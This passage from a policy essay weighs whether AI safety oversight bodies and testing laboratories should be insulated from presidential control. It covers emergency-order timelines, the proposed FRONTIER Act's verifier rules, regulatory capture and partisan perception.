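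The company bears the cost of the later steps. If it earns $50 million a week from the model, a mistaken 14-day order costs it $100 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, a mistaken provisional order could last 45 days and cost about $320 million. But a short limit also rushes the laboratory, which may need three weeks to test a complicated model properly. The judge could be allowed to grant a single one-week extension at the laboratory's request.

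The slowest steps come before any emergency, when the government has to write thresholds, license laboratories and give their staff security clearances. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for the rules on verifiers alone, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first licence to hire a verifier. If a dangerous model appeared before this work was finished, officials would have to improvise again.

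If the laboratory found the flaw in all three models, officials would have to restrict the other two or explain why not. If it found the flaw only in the first model, that model's developer could still think officials enjoyed punishing it, but its customers would have much less reason to ignore the order.

### The case against insulation

Insulation means rules that limit elected politicians' control over particular decisions. The most basic objection is that voters ought to have that control, because they can remove a president who restricts AI too much or too little but cannot remove a judge or a private laboratory. The majority in *Slaughter* made a constitutional version of this argument. The objection is especially strong where safety involves a choice of values. For example, the FRONTIER Act would have private verifiers judge whether a developer reduces risk enough for a model's benefits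 to outweigh its dangers, and people with the same facts could reasonably disagree about that.

Defenders can reply that Congress would insulate only the findings of fact. A laboratory would report how often a model broke into the simulated grid, and elected officials would decide how often is too often. These two tasks can't be separated completely, because whoever designs the simulation affects the result. But voters can judge a president's choices better when they have a trustworthy account of the facts, so some insulation may increase democratic control.

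An agency that politicians can't control may also come to favour the industry it deals with every day. This is likely in AI because a few companies employ most of the experts and would be almost the only customers for outside tests. If the agency were under political control, a president could at least dismiss an official who favoured the industry. But the industry can influence politicians too, and AI companies and their executives have spent heavily on elections. Assigning testers to companies at random, paying them from a common fund and limiting moves between the laboratories and the companies would reduce the risk. These measures would also shrink the pool of qualified testers, perhaps enough to make the tests worse.

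Finally, the protected body can look partisan too. Reporters routinely mention which president appointed a judge, and the appeals court ruling on the Pentagon's designation didn't end the argument about its motives. If a commission reserves seats for each party, its members have party labels from the start. Democratic governors called their public health alliance nonpartisan, but that didn't make it look nonpartisan. The journal *Nature* lost much of its credibility with Trump supporters by endorsing a candidate.

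Politically insulated bodies can help reduce partisan suspicion by keeping their members out of campaigns and publishing results that embarrass both parties. A vote in which some members go against their own side's apparent interest is also more convincing than any claim to be neutral. But a body needs years of decisions to earn a reputation for impartiality, and its first important decision may involve a company that the president has already attacked.

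The timing of the law also affects whether it looks partisan. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to take up AI legislation that the White House may resist. If they protected AI officials from presidential control that year, many Republicans would see the law as aimed at Trump. Congress could reduce this suspicion by delaying the protections until January 2029, because nobody yet knows which party will hold the presidency then. But the delay would give Trump's officials two more years to restrict models without those protections.
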